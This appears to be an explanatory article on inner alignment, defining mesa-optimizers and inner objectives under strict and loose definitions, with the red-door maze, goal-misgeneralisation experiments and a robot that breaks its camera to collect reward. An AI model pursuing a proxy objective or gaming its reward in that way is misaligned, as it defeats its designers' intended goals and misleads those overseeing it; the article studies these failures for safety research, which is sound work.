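# What it means for a trained model to have an objective: strict and loose definitions of inner optimisation

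## Training objectives and the objectives that models acquire

In AI safety research, an inner objective is an objective that a trained model itself pursues, as distinct from the objective its developers trained it on. The model is usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a criterion of good performance, and an automatic procedure searches for weights that do well by it. Choosing the criterion does not tell them what the finished network works towards, or whether it works towards anything. Researchers also disagree about what it would take for a network to have an objective at all.

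### How training shapes a network

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, starts from a network that has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels comes to 30,000 numbers, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. The network turns these 30,000 numbers into a single one, which should be close to 0 for a dog and close to 1 for a cat. To score its answers the developers use a *loss function*, which measures how far the answers lie from the correct labels. A common choice is the squared error over K labelled pictures:

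$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(y_k-f(x_k;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, x_k for a picture, y_k for its correct label and f(x_k; θ) for the network's answer.

The next job is to lower J. Hanada pictures a ball on uneven ground in complete darkness, where the position of the ball stands for the weights and the height of the ground for the loss. One lets the ball roll a little, stops it, and lets it roll again. In symbols, each weight moves a small step against the slope of the loss,

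$$\theta_i \;\rightarrow\; \theta_i-\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i},$$

and if the step size ε is small enough, the loss falls every time until the slope is close to zero. This is *gradient descent*. It ends in some hollow in the ground, which may or may not be the lowest one.

The loss in this formula depends only on the network's answers, so two networks that give the same answers to the training pictures have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently. Developers sometimes add a penalty on the weights, for instance to keep them small, but this is a very coarse way of selecting for particular internal computations.

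Many tasks come without correct labels. In *reinforcement learning*, the network, called a policy or an agent, chooses actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are a typical case. The agent sees an 8-by-8 maze as an image and moves one cell at a time. It gets +1 for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other move. The episode ends after at most 200 moves. An agent that reaches the cross on its sixth move earns a total of 0.5. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with high reward become more probable. In the simplest version, the *policy gradient*, it treats the network's actions as if they were correct answers and scales the adjustment by the reward that followed.

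Training selects among possible models according to their loss or expected reward. This criterion is the *outer objective*.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes its output from its input and those weights. The maze agent will walk to the red cross whether or not anybody is still awarding points. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about learned algorithms in general, saying that after training the output "no longer depends on the base objective", which is its name for the outer objective. The outer objective explains how the weights got their values, but the trained network does not necessarily compute that objective.

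For reinforcement learning, the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, a reward for picking up trash reinforces whatever routines for recognising and seeking trash were active at the time. The essay predicts that an agent trained this way will not come to value the reward signal above all else, but this is contested. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Both views are compatible with the more modest observation that a trained network runs on its weights alone.

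### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimised to do* from what it *optimises for*, so a trained network need not optimise for anything itself. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a human designer searched through possible tools and chose one that worked. The designer was optimising, but the cap runs no procedure, so it optimises for nothing even though it has a purpose. On their account, the same is true of most image classifiers. Training has optimised them to make few errors, but a classifier does not generally carry out any optimisation when it labels a picture.

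A network could, however, run its own optimisation. It might predict the results of several plans, score those results by some criterion stored in its weights, and act on the plan with the best score. There would then be two optimisers, which Hubinger and colleagues name as follows.

- The *base optimizer* is the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent. The *base objective* is the criterion by which it selects among models.
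- A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which it selects among its own possible outputs. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above.)

Programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, insofar as the algorithm it runs is an optimisation, and not a small agent inside it. A network that doesn't run an optimisation algorithm has no mesa-objective.

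The relation between the two objectives fits in two lines, if one assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own criterion:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

The left-hand formula describes training, which picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on O_base. The right-hand formula describes the trained network, which acts by the policy that scores highest on O_mesa given those weights. O_mesa does not appear in the left-hand formula, so training affects it only through the behaviour it produces. Any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour on the training data will therefore score equally well in training.

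Why would training ever produce a network that searches, when it could produce one that has good responses ready-made? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let the base optimizer have P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs a policy of its own. It can spend f(x) of them on a network able to do x bits of search for itself, and must spread the rest over all N situations. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

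$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose that producing a network capable of 10 bits of search uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, plain tuning delivers 100 bits to each, while the searching network gets 80 + 10 = 90, so plain tuning does better. With 100 situations, plain tuning delivers 10 bits to each and the searching network gets 8 + 10 = 18, so search does much better. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the model's simplifying assumptions questionable, and the model leaves out whether gradient descent could find such a network. The paper also expects mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The model supports the fairly limited conclusion that varied tasks create some pull towards search.

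The best-known illustration from Hubinger and colleagues comes from biology. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced humans, who plan and choose but mostly do not care how common their genes become. Some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but both the analogy and their vocabulary have spread. Hanada still teaches the terms "mesa-optimizer" and "inner alignment" to physics-minded undergraduates, with contraception as one of the examples.

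### The outer and the inner alignment problem

A system can go wrong in more than one place, because the designers' intentions and the two objectives can all differ. The *outer alignment problem* is the problem of closing the gap between the intended goal, which is what the designers want the system to do, and the outer objective. Hanada describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that receives a reward whenever it detects no trash. It can earn that reward by breaking its own camera. The fault is in the reward, which doesn't capture what the designers intended.

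Carefully designed rewards can have the same problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between a true objective and the proxy used for learning. In its driving example, the true objective is to drive safely and comfortably. This requires judgement across a very wide range of situations, and nobody knows how to write all of that down as a loss function. A car can then improve on the proxy while its driving becomes less safe or comfortable.

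Hubinger and colleagues first defined the *inner alignment problem* as the problem of closing the gap between the outer objective and the mesa-objective. They call it "inner" because both objectives belong to the machine learning system, whereas the outer problem lies between the system and the people outside it. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because a network trained on a flawless reward may still acquire a different objective, and a network that adopts its reward perfectly will also pursue any flaws in it. Under the original definition, only a mesa-optimizer can have an inner alignment problem, but some later writers have dropped this restriction.

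### The red-door maze

A toy example in the 2019 paper isolates the inner problem. Developers train an agent by reinforcement learning to find its way through mazes, and reward it for reaching a door:

$$O_{\text{base}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reached a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

There is nothing wrong with this reward, since the designers do want the agent to reach doors. But all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. Consider now a different objective:

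$$O_{\text{alt}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reached something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If only the doors are red during training, every episode gets the same score under both objectives. The scores can differ when the developers put the agent into new mazes, where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

| What the agent reaches | Where it occurs | O_base | O_alt |
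|---|---|---|---|
| a red door | training mazes | 1 | 1 |
| a blue door | new mazes | 1 | 0 |
| a red object that is not a door | new mazes | 0 | 1 |

An agent with high reward in training might do any of three things in the new mazes. It might reliably go to the blue doors, which Hubinger and colleagues call *robust alignment*. It might reliably go to the red objects, which they call *pseudo-alignment*. In that case, the agent is still good at getting through mazes but uses that skill to reach the wrong thing. Or it might wander without reaching anything in particular, because even its skill failed to carry over. Developers cannot tell from the training rewards which of these to expect, because all three agents may have earned the same reward.

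Researchers have since run similar experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports one in which an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The experimenters then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it could reach the gem only by passing through the line. Neither choice is a mistake in the sense that the blue-door case allows, because nothing in training had settled whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

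Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up by evaluating over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze, across more than 10 million episodes. They attribute the apparent preference for colour to the agents having learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel, one of the three numbers that make up each pixel, and they describe the choice of channel as arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, could change what an agent preferred. So the outer objective and the training mazes may not determine what an agent will pursue. "It prefers yellow" may also be a loose summary of what the network responds to, and neither experiment establishes whether the agent compares possible destinations or simply heads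 for whatever triggers its detector.

The same doubt applies to the red-door agent. Suppose that in several new mazes it passes the blue door and goes to a red object, and an observer says that it wants red things. It is unclear whether the observer is making a claim about a part of the network or about the agent's behaviour.

Under the strict definition, an agent has the inner objective of reaching red objects if some circuit in its network, possibly a very large one, scores possible outcomes by whether the agent reaches something red, and a search uses those scores to choose what the agent does. Without such a circuit and search, the agent has no inner objective, even if it reliably ends up at red objects.

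Under the loose definition, an agent wants red things if its behaviour works towards reaching them. A set of reflexes that turns the agent towards anything red would count as much as a planner would.

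## The strict definition: a circuit that scores outcomes and a search that uses it

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the strict definition: a system is an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar. Gradient descent fits this definition, and so does a planning algorithm, which searches through possible plans.

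Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". Suppose a planning program solves a thousand mazes, and someone copies its moves into a table with one row for every position in every maze. The table gives the same moves as the program in those mazes, but it only looks them up. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

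The 2019 paper also acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. Without one, and with only poor tools for looking inside networks, it is hard to judge whether a given model is an optimizer. The meanings of "search" and "explicitly represented" are also very open to dispute, so it helps to break the process into parts.

### Four components

A network with an inner objective in the strict sense does four things. It generates *candidates* (options such as plans) and *predicts the outcome* of each one. Its *evaluator* scores each predicted outcome. The network then *selects* the candidate with the best score and acts on it.

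*An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* is a forum essay on the 2019 paper, and a reader's comment under it writes a mesa-optimizer as m(x) = φ(argmax g_x(σ)). In this formula g_x(σ) covers both the prediction and the scoring. Separating the two gives

$$m(x)=\varphi\Bigl(\arg\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\;E\bigl(W(x,\sigma)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

- x is the input, for instance an image of the maze.
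- σ is a candidate, and Σ is the set of candidates.
- W is the world model, which predicts what would follow from σ in situation x.
- E is the evaluator, which turns a predicted outcome into a number.
- "arg max" means the candidate with the highest number.
- φ is the step from the chosen candidate to the network's output m(x).

The formula needs φ because a candidate and an output can be different kinds of thing. For example, a candidate may be a six-move plan, while the network outputs one move at a time. In that case, φ takes the first move of the chosen plan.

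Suppose the red-door agent enters a new maze with a blue door on the left, a red crate on the right and a dead end straight ahead. It considers three plans.

| Plan σ | Predicted outcome W(x, σ) | Score from a "door" evaluator | Score from a "red" evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, 4 moves | standing at a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| right, 6 moves | standing at a red crate | 0 | 1 |
| straight on, 3 moves | standing at a dead end | 0 | 0 |

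With the door evaluator, the left-hand plan scores highest, so the agent first moves left. If an experimenter swaps in the red evaluator and changes nothing else, the agent considers the same three plans and predicts the same three outcomes, but it goes right. Its knowledge of the maze and its planning skill have not changed. In the training mazes, where the doors are the only red things, the swap would make no difference.

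The formula also lets us distinguish two failures that produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent has the door evaluator, but its world model wrongly predicts a door where the red crate stands and a dead end where the blue door is. This agent also walks to the crate, although it has the objective the designers wanted. Correcting its beliefs about the maze would send it to the door, whereas an agent with the red evaluator would walk to the crate even with accurate beliefs.

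### Outcomes, plans and very large circuits

The formula is narrower than the 2019 wording, under which the objective function can score outputs or plans directly. For example, a network might approximate the square root of 2 by trying 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. It computes (x² − 2)² for each, gets about 0.096, 0.002 and 0.063, and returns 1.4, which has the lowest score. This network is an optimizer by the 2019 wording because it searches through possible outputs using an explicit criterion. Under the strict definition, it has no inner objective because it evaluates only the number, not what might happen as a result of returning it.

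A second comment under *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* suggests that a mesa-objective will evaluate things in the AI's world model or, if there is no real world model, "more local things like actions themselves". The difference would show up if somebody cut a hole in the maze wall, opening a shortcut to the red crate. An agent that scores outcomes would give the shortcut a high score as soon as its world model included the hole, while an agent that scores plans by their form, say by how closely they resemble plans that worked before, might give it a low one.

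What might be called the giant-circuit reading allows the evaluator to be very large, even though the word "circuit" suggests something small, such as a handful of neurons that detect red. Training may have shaped all of the evaluator, and it may be spread over much of the network, as long as it maps represented outcomes to a score. This reading is reasonable because judging whether a room is clean, or whether a chess position is promising, takes a lot of knowledge, and no short formula in the network could do it.

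A network's architecture can also force its evaluator to be spread across several layers. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. Information in a transformer passes through a fixed series of layers and cannot return to a layer it has already passed through, so a network that needs the same evaluation at several stages has to learn it separately at each one. A transformer's evaluator might therefore consist of several near-copies at different layers, none of which would be "the" objective.

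The outcomes may be just as hard to recognise. Strong chess players remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, and they use concepts that don't depend on the exact squares, such as a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one). NicholasKees and janus expect a network that searches to use similarly compressed concepts of its own, so its "predicted outcome" need not resemble a picture of the board.

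### What "explicitly represented" requires

Being readable by researchers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be explicit. Researchers try to read representations with *probes*, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. NicholasKees and janus describe work on AlphaZero, a system that plays chess and other board games, in which probes could predict concepts such as king safety from the intermediate layers. They object that such a probe may be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even a correct probe would show only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. The more a network compresses a representation, the more it looks like noise to an outsider, and an objective that nobody has decoded could still govern what the network does.

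A more demanding requirement is that the objective be separable from the rest of the system. Hand-written search programs meet it easily. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which many board-game programs use to explore sequences of moves, takes an evaluation function as one of its parts. *A\**, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes the coordinates of a destination. In both cases a programmer can change the target and leave the rest of the program alone. NicholasKees and janus call this property *retargetability*, and argue that a general-purpose search must have it to work on many problems. They think even a network with a single final goal would gain something from developing it, since breaking a problem into subproblems gives the search a new target each time.

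Learned networks may be much less tidy, since the same weights could help both to predict where a corridor leads and to score what lies at the end of it. In a third comment under *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*, the commenter proposes replacing the inner objective with another one, at least in thought, and comparing the outputs. The commenter adds that this relies on a questionable assumption that the optimisation procedure can be cleanly separated from its goal. Requiring the evaluator to occupy its own part of the network seems too strict. But the strict definition does require that some change to the network would alter the scores and leave the predictions roughly as they were. If no such change exists even in principle, the network's objective can't be distinguished from its predictions, and saying that it has an evaluator adds nothing to a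 description of the network as a whole.

The most important requirement is that the scores affect what the network does. A maze network might learn to predict its own reward accurately as a by-product of training, yet choose its moves without using that prediction. The prediction would be readable and separable, but it would not be the agent's objective. The natural test is to change the score and see whether the choice changes with it, though it is hard to change the score alone. NicholasKees and janus ask what it would mean to make a chess network represent the king as safe without disturbing many other things it represents about the board.

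Under the strict definition, a representation is explicit if the network causally uses it and it is separable at least in function. Whether anyone can read it depends on how good researchers' tools are.

### Networks that score actions, and networks in general

Many agents score every available action and take the one with the highest score. In *Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, the score Q(x, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation x. In the new maze, a Q-learning network might output 0.2 for left, 0.9 for right and 0.1 for each of the other two directions, so the agent would go right. This process has candidates, scores and a maximum, and the 2019 wording allows candidates to be outputs, which raises the question of whether the network has an objective.

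The examples in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues suggest that picking the highest of several scores does not by itself make a network an optimiser. The paper the group wrote treats TreeQN, a Q-learning agent with a tree search over predicted states built into the calculation of its scores, as an optimiser by design, and imagines an ordinary Q-learning network that learns a similar algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues also think that an ordinary Q-learning network that played chess well would plausibly have to search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. These examples would make little sense if picking the highest score were already enough. An image classifier also scores every label and outputs the best one, and the paper says that classifiers do not generally optimise anything.

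The strict definition depends on how the network produced the 0.9. In one possible network, a detector for red on the right-hand side feeds straight into the score for "right". In another, the network predicts where each of the four moves would lead, and an evaluator scores the four predictions. The second network has an inner objective, even though it searches only four candidates, one step ahead, and the first has none. Both may output the same numbers, but an experimenter could tell them apart because only the second contains predictions that can be changed. Changing its prediction for "right" from a red crate to a dead end should lower the score for that move.

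If evaluators may be enormous and diffuse, though, there is a risk that every network qualifies. Take any network f at all. Let the candidates be its possible outputs, let the "outcome" of a candidate σ be the pair (x, σ), and define

$$E(x,\sigma)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\sigma=f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The highest-scoring candidate is always f(x), so the formula fits both the cat-and-dog classifier and the table of maze moves. The "giant circuit" here is just the whole network under another name. To exclude such trivial fits, the formula has to describe steps that the network actually carries out, and four conditions largely ensure that it does.

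- The network represents alternatives. While it processes one input, it has internal states that stand for the predicted outcomes of at least two candidates. The cat-and-dog classifier has no state that stands for what would happen if it answered "dog".
- The scores come before the choice. The evaluator works from the predicted outcome, without first being given the answer. The trick evaluator above fails this condition, because it has to know f(x) before it can score anything.
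- The same mapping from outcomes to scores serves many cases. Reaching the red crate scores high whether the crate is on the left or the right, and whichever plan leads there. Several copies of an evaluator are fine if they compute the same mapping.
- The scores drive the choice. If an experimenter raises the score of a rejected plan above all the others, the network switches to that plan.

The commenter who proposed replacing the inner objective adds that the selected candidate has to depend on the input. If a network settles on the same σ every time, we can treat σ as a constant that training wrote into the weights, and the network isn't selecting anything when it runs.

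An evaluator could satisfy all these conditions even if it involved half of a network's weights. The conditions are harder to check for a large evaluator, though, because an experimenter has to know what to change. They can also be met to varying degrees. A network might compare two plans at junctions but act without comparing plans in corridors, or its scores might slightly influence a choice that mostly depends on something else. The conditions exclude the trick evaluator, but they don't sharply separate networks that have inner objectives from networks that don't.

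### Direct and amortised optimisation

The difference between the two Q-learning networks is an example of a more general one. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the researcher Beren, distinguishes two ways of getting a good answer to a problem. A *direct* optimiser searches for the best answer when the problem arrives. An *amortised* optimiser has learned from earlier problems and their solutions, and maps the new problem straight to an answer. To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses. Here, collecting the solutions and training on them takes a lot of work, but each answer after that takes little.

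A reader's comment under the essay reduces the distinction to two formulas. With slightly different letters, the direct optimiser computes

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{y\in A}L(x,y),$$

where A is the set of possible answers and L measures how bad an answer is. The amortised optimiser computes

$$g(x)=f_{\hat\theta}(x),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,f_\theta(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

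where D is a collection of problems x with their solutions y, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the solution. The second line also contains a minimum, but the search for it took place during training. When a new x comes in, the amortised optimiser only evaluates f.

A chess program based on tree search needs the rules of the game and a great deal of computing power, and it can then play as well as that power allows. An amortised player would have to train on millions of games. Another comment under the essay gives an example from language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers by how good they are. They can then generate, say, a hundred answers to a question, score them all and return the best, which is direct optimisation. Or they can train the language model on the scores until its first attempt tends to be good, which is amortised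 optimisation.

On unfamiliar problems, a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave quite unlike it did before, whereas an amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function generalises. The essay argues that amortised systems are therefore probably safer, since their behaviour should stay close to their training data. One commenter replies that this mistakes the behaviour of current networks for a limit on what amortised training can produce. The reply has some force, because a network trained in the amortised way may contain a direct optimiser.

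The essay's postscript describes mesa-optimisation in these terms. Almost all present-day machine learning, including supervised training and the simpler forms of reinforcement learning, is amortised optimisation. Mesa-optimisation occurs if this training produces a direct optimiser inside the network, which it might do because searching is the best way to solve some problems. A network that remains entirely amortised has no inner objective in the strict sense, though it may well act as if it had one, because the solutions it learned from were good by some criterion.

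Many systems mix the two methods. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, runs a tree search in which one learned function proposes promising moves and another estimates how good a position is, so the search need not follow every line to the end of the game. The search is direct, and the learned functions it uses are amortised. This fits the strict definition, which requires a search over candidates but does not specify how the evaluator produces its scores. Any search has to stop somewhere and use a score that it does not check by searching further.

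The essay expresses doubt that present architectures make it easy for a network trained in the usual way to learn to search. A *forward pass*, one run of the network from input to output, has a fixed length, and tree search needs repetition and branching. NicholasKees and janus likewise point out that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps can run in sequence, which excludes algorithms that list and evaluate large numbers of states. But a commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objects that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires, and that the space of networks without loops is surprisingly rich.

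The cap applies only to a single forward pass. Each piece of text a language model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a search could extend over many passes. The essay treats step-by-step prompting as a way to elicit a basic kind of direct optimisation. A network that never compares two plans within one pass might still compare them in the text it writes, so whether it has an inner objective may depend on whether one examines a single pass or the whole sequence.

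### What counts as search

The strict definition has so far relied on a simple picture of search, in which a system lists options and scores them. NicholasKees and janus argue that researchers do not really know what search is. Nearly everybody accepts Monte Carlo tree search and A\* as examples, but people disagree about natural selection and gradient descent. All of these processes tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to improve the next candidates. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski calls such processes *selection* and contrasts them with *control* processes, such as a thermostat's. He finds both concepts meaningful and does not want to confine the word "optimization" to selection as the 2019 definition does.

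People often solve problems without going through candidate solutions. A chess player may begin by looking for threats and, once she sees that her queen is under attack, ignore every plan that does nothing about it. In the toy model of search, picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. If only 16 plans deal with the threat, noticing it supplies 6 of those bits before she has scored any plans. Constraints can also be useful for many goals. Someone planning a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to the airport, almost regardless of the destination.

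A network that worked like this would only partly fit the formula. It might represent threats without ever representing all 1,024 plans, and its evaluator might score only the 16 that remain. This still counts as search in the strict sense, because the network compares the predicted outcomes of several candidates and chooses by their scores. But if the constraints leave exactly one plan, the network has nothing to compare, so the strict definition assigns it no inner objective, even if it derived the constraints from a goal.

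The difficulty is clearer with a guidance computer that stores a target's coordinates and a model of the rocket's motion, and finds the right thrust by solving an equation. The target is explicitly represented by any reasonable standard, and if an engineer replaces only the coordinates, the thrust changes accordingly. The computer lacks an inner objective in the strict sense only because it calculates the thrust without searching through alternatives.

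One can accept this result or take it as a sign that search is the wrong requirement. Hubinger and colleagues leave room for the second view in a footnote, where they explain that their real worry is optimisation towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

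The vagueness also affects experiments. NicholasKees and janus warn that researchers often test a much narrower hypothesis than the one they care about. They may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but test only whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can detect. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the candidates, and it may miss a search over threats, or over compressed concepts that nobody thought to look for. A negative result with one such method is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no inner objective in the strict sense.

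## The loose definition: working towards a goal, whatever the mechanism

Under the loose definition, a model has an inner objective if its behaviour works towards some goal, whether or not a search produces that behaviour. A researcher who found no search in the red-door agent could still say that it pursues red objects. The difficulty is in defining "works towards". Some writers infer a goal from the record of what the agent does. Others ask whether assuming a goal helps to predict the agent's behaviour, or whether the agent reaches the same end from many starting points. These approaches overlap, but they can give different answers for the same system.

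### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Hubinger and colleagues define a model's *behavioural objective* as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. For the red-door agent, this would mean finding a reward under which the moves recorded in many mazes were good choices.

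The objective that the method recovers depends on how skilful it assumes the agent to be. Suppose the agent always detours along the left-hand wall on its way to a red crate. If the method assumes that the agent acts perfectly, it must treat the detour as part of the goal, so the recovered objective rewards both red things and left-hand walls. Every other oddity enters the objective in the same way, until the objective just restates the policy and the agent can never do badly by it. If the method allows for mistakes, it may attribute the detour to clumsy navigation and recover the simpler objective of reaching red things. This is closer to what people usually mean by a goal, but somebody has to decide which oddities are mistakes and which are unusual preferences, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell them apart.

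Limited data causes a similar problem, because a finite set of recordings fits many rewards. The method could rule out far more of them if it had a record of what the agent would do in every possible maze, but anyone with that record would already know how the agent behaves and would hardly need to know its objective.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* as the view that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. An observer who assumes that the agent wants red things can look at a new maze, find the crate, and predict where the agent will be in twenty moves without knowing any of its weights.

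But usefulness depends on what the observer already knows. In the comments on his essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett gives two reasons for modelling something as an optimiser. We may know that it searches internally, or we may know so little about it that "it is pursuing a goal" is our best model. He expects more detailed models to replace the second kind once somebody looks inside. Taken literally, this would mean that a network could lose its goal just because a researcher had learned how it works. It seems better to fix in advance what the observer knows, such as the maze's layout and the agent's past moves, and then ask whether assuming a goal helps predict the agent's behaviour. Another commenter on the essay thinks goals are more than an interpretation, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals.

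### Reaching the same end despite disturbance

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation without mentioning goals or minds. An *optimizing system* is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1.0 and takes small steps down the slope until the estimate settles near 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the program brings it back to about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint allows any number as a starting estimate, which is slightly too broad. A negative estimate would settle at −1.414, so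 the basin has an edge, as Flint says every basin does.

Billiard balls rolling on a table eventually come to rest, but if somebody moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. They have no target that they still reach after a disturbance. A satellite doesn't have one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A tree does meet the loose definition, because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch and can even regrow from the stump.

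Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties that come in degrees.

- *Robustness* is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any point on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. With a robot that wants the ball at the bottom, the system can also cope with barriers.
- *Duality* is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate, whereas no part of a tree optimises the rest.
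- *Retargetability* is the possibility of giving the system a new target by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no change of that size will do it for the ball alone.

To apply this to the red-door agent, an experimenter could start it in various corners of a new maze, or move the crate while it is walking. If it ends up at the crate in nearly all trials, the agent and the maze together form an optimizing system with "agent at a red object" as the target. Flint considers whole systems and thinks the question of which part is the optimiser often has no answer. For example, he declines to say whether a man's liver optimises for income, though the man could not earn money without it. Finding the *model's* objective therefore also requires duality and retargetability. If changing a few weights reliably sends the agent to blue objects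 instead, there is a good case that the target is in the network rather than in the shape of the maze.

Flint does not say how small the target set has to be. A system that avoids just one of a million configurations still moves towards a slightly smaller set. Since he treats optimisation as a matter of degree, he can call such a system an extremely weak optimizing system, which is how he describes the universe as it moves towards maximum disorder.

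### Control without search

Abram Demski reaches a similar position from the distinction he draws in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try out many options, while a *control* process gets only one path through the world. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using partial feedback from its sensors and can't go back to try another route. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a randomly chosen option, but judging the missile requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. The target also need not be written down anywhere inside the missile.

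Demski orders several things from least to most agent-like. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to steer. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it is too high or too low. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat and achieves a good deal without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world but probably steers by fixed formulae, while a chess program compares large numbers of moves. Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser, but Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before that point.

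In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski claims that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search. He proposes the wider term *mesa-controller* for a trained model that steers effectively towards an objective by any strategy, including thermostat-like rules and memorised interventions. He argues that equally effective models are equally worrying, whatever algorithms they run. He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends. Methods range from trying every possible strategy to looking up the answer in a table. The intermediate cases include searches guided by rules of thumb, iterative methods such as Newton's, calculus, which finds a solution directly, and decision trees, which are already close to tables. Demski proposes including all of them to avoid having to decide which ones count as search.

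This definition is very broad. Demski reports an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that it covers any highly competent policy. Demski responds by requiring that a mesa-controller not be *totally myopic*. A system that only tries to answer the current question as well as it can, for example, may be very competent without pushing the world in any particular direction. Demski says he is not sure how to define "totally myopic", so the revised definition is unfinished.

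He also considers a narrower definition, under which a model counts if it represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to plan, with or without a search. The guidance computer that solves an equation for its thrust would qualify. His argument for this definition is that a model without such a representation might learn one bad habit by accident, but there would be little reason to expect its other bad habits to serve the same goal. He thinks the argument is worth keeping in mind but not strong enough to justify replacing the wider definition.

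### A formal measure

Unlike the definitions above, MacDermott and colleagues' version of Dennett's idea is a numerical measure, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

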